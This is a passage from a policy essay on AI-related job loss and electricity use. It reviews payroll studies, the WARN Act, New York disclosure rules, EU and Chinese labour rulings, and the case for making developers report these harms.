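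Some of the better evidence on AI and job loss comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI can do and tracks employment by age group from late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study compares workers within the same firm to rule out trouble at particular companies. Other causes are still possible, because technology companies had hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT came out.

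In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Adopting chatbots had almost no effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

The two results can both be true. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, and their data end in 2024. A company that needs fewer junior staff may keep its current employees and advertise fewer openings, so the loss falls on people who never appear in its records. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found this pattern in a study of 285,000 American firms, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for staff to integrate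 generative AI into its work. Six quarters after adoption, junior employment at these firms was 7.7 percent lower than at the others, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissed more. The adopters may have differed from other firms in ways the data do not show.

The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. All this evidence predates the AI agents of late 2026, which can finish much longer tasks, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many jobs those agents will replace.

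### What labor law does about it

The main American law on mass layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or dismissing large numbers of people at one. An employer that gives no notice owes the workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The telephone company that replaced 40,000 call center workers with a chatbot, described earlier, would owe in wages:

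40,000 × $45,000 × 60/365 ≈ $296 million

If the company gives proper notice, it owes nothing under the WARN Act, and the workers still lose $1.8 billion a year. Unemployment insurance replaces part of their pay, usually for up to 26 weeks. The act does not require a company to justify the layoffs or say whether AI caused them. The Labor Department cannot enforce the act, so workers have to sue.

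The company could also avoid the act altogether. Suppose that 30 percent of its call center staff leave each year, as they might in a job with high turnover, and that it stops replacing them. After four years the number left would be:

40,000 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 9,600

More than 30,000 jobs would disappear without any layoffs, notices or dismissed workers who could complain. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right about how AI affects employment, this kind of job loss matters more than layoffs.

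Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has asked employers whether automation contributed to the cuts. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said it did. AI may have played no part in these layoffs, or the companies may have found it easier not to report its role, and the state has no simple way to check.

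Hawley, who asked for the data center survey, also sponsors the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act with Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. The bill, introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled because of it. The count of unfilled positions would include those at the telephone company's shrinking call center. The reports would still depend on employers' own account of their reasons, which has not worked well in New York.

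EU law requires more than notice. Under the Collective Redundancies Directive, an employer planning mass dismissals must explain its reasons to workers' representatives and consult them about ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals. The employer can still go ahead after the consultation, and the directive does not apply to jobs the employer leaves unfilled.

Chinese rulings have given some dismissed workers a stronger claim. China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities published the case of a man named Liu, who collected map data by hand until his company automated the work with AI and dismissed him on this ground. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that the company had chosen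 to adopt AI, so the change was not an outside event like a natural disaster, and the company could not make the employee bear the consequences of its own decision.

A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case publicized in spring 2026. A technology company had used AI to take over a quality-control employee's work and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court held that replacement by AI did not meet the legal test and that the offer was unreasonable.

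A worker who wins such a case can ask for the job back or for double the usual severance of a month's pay for each year of service. Neither ruling forbids companies to replace people with AI. Published cases guide other Chinese tribunals but do not formally bind them. Another article of the same law expressly allows larger layoffs after a "major technological innovation", provided the employer first tries to change the workers' contracts and consults the union or the staff. A single employee may therefore be better protected than a whole department, and people who were never hired have no claim.

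### Testing the case for leaving both out

People who want to keep electricity use and job loss out of AI risk rules argue that both are known or intended effects, that no single model causes them, and that other laws deal with them. These arguments don't apply equally to the two harms.

AI is known to use electricity, but the amount is uncertain. Estimates for the United States in 2030 range from 521 to 843 TWh, and researchers disagree about whether households have paid for the growth so far. Job loss is even less certain. But meter readings and payroll records would reduce the uncertainty about both, so it is a stronger reason to collect better statistics than to list electricity use and job loss as AI risks.

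The argument from intention is weaker. In Liu's case, the arbitrators counted the employer's intention against it because a company that chooses a change can be expected to pay for it. Intention may help decide whether a harm is a safety failure, but it is a poor reason to conclude that nobody is responsible.

Higher electricity bills and slower hiring usually come from many companies at once. The gas turbines in Memphis are an exception because one developer ran them to power its own models, so the neighbors knew whom to sue. But the harm came from burning gas, and an agency that examines AI models has no special skill in measuring turbine exhaust.

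The strongest reason to exclude electricity use from the AI risk rules is that other laws already cover it. Utility commissions can change rates, regulators can refuse air permits and voters can stop construction, though they act slowly and often without good data. American labor law gives no one comparable power over job loss. It delays mass layoffs by 60 days and does nothing about a hiring freeze.

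### What AI risk rules could add

Supporters of including both harms point to these gaps and to the lack of any authority that considers all the effects together. For example, no single body weighs lower bills against higher emissions when a developer builds its own gas plant. An AI regulator would not solve this unless legislators also gave it power over electricity rates, air permits and land use, which no AI law has done so far. The EU's AI Office can ask how much energy a model consumed, but it cannot require a data center to pollute less.

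Adding electricity use and job loss to a list of AI risks would not necessarily change much. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to consider risks to the environment and economic security, but may decide that neither is systemic. California's law would still not cover layoffs if it dropped its single-incident rule, because layoffs also fail its test of how the harm comes about. Expert lists can include both harms, as the MIT repository does, without imposing duties on anyone.

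The best argument for including electricity use and job loss in AI risk rules is that developers can address them in ways nobody else can. A developer decides where to train a model, how efficient to make it and whether to pay for the grid connection, and it knows how much electricity each kind of request uses. In 2025, Google estimated that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. That median is a poor guide to the electricity used by long agent tasks, though, and few companies have published as much. Developers have less control over job loss, because employers decide whom to dismiss or not to hire. But developers can see which tasks their customers hand over to AI, often well before the effects appear in payroll data. Anthropic already publishes research on which tasks people hand over to its Claude models.

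A duty on developers to report electricity use and job losses would fit AI law better than a duty to keep those harms below some acceptable level. The electricity reports would give existing regulators data they lack. The job reports would help measure the problem, but workers would still need labor law to provide notice of large reductions in hiring, or severance pay like China's. Hawley has asked for both kinds of data. The Energy Information Administration can collect the electricity data under a 1974 law, but collecting the job data would require a new act of Congress.
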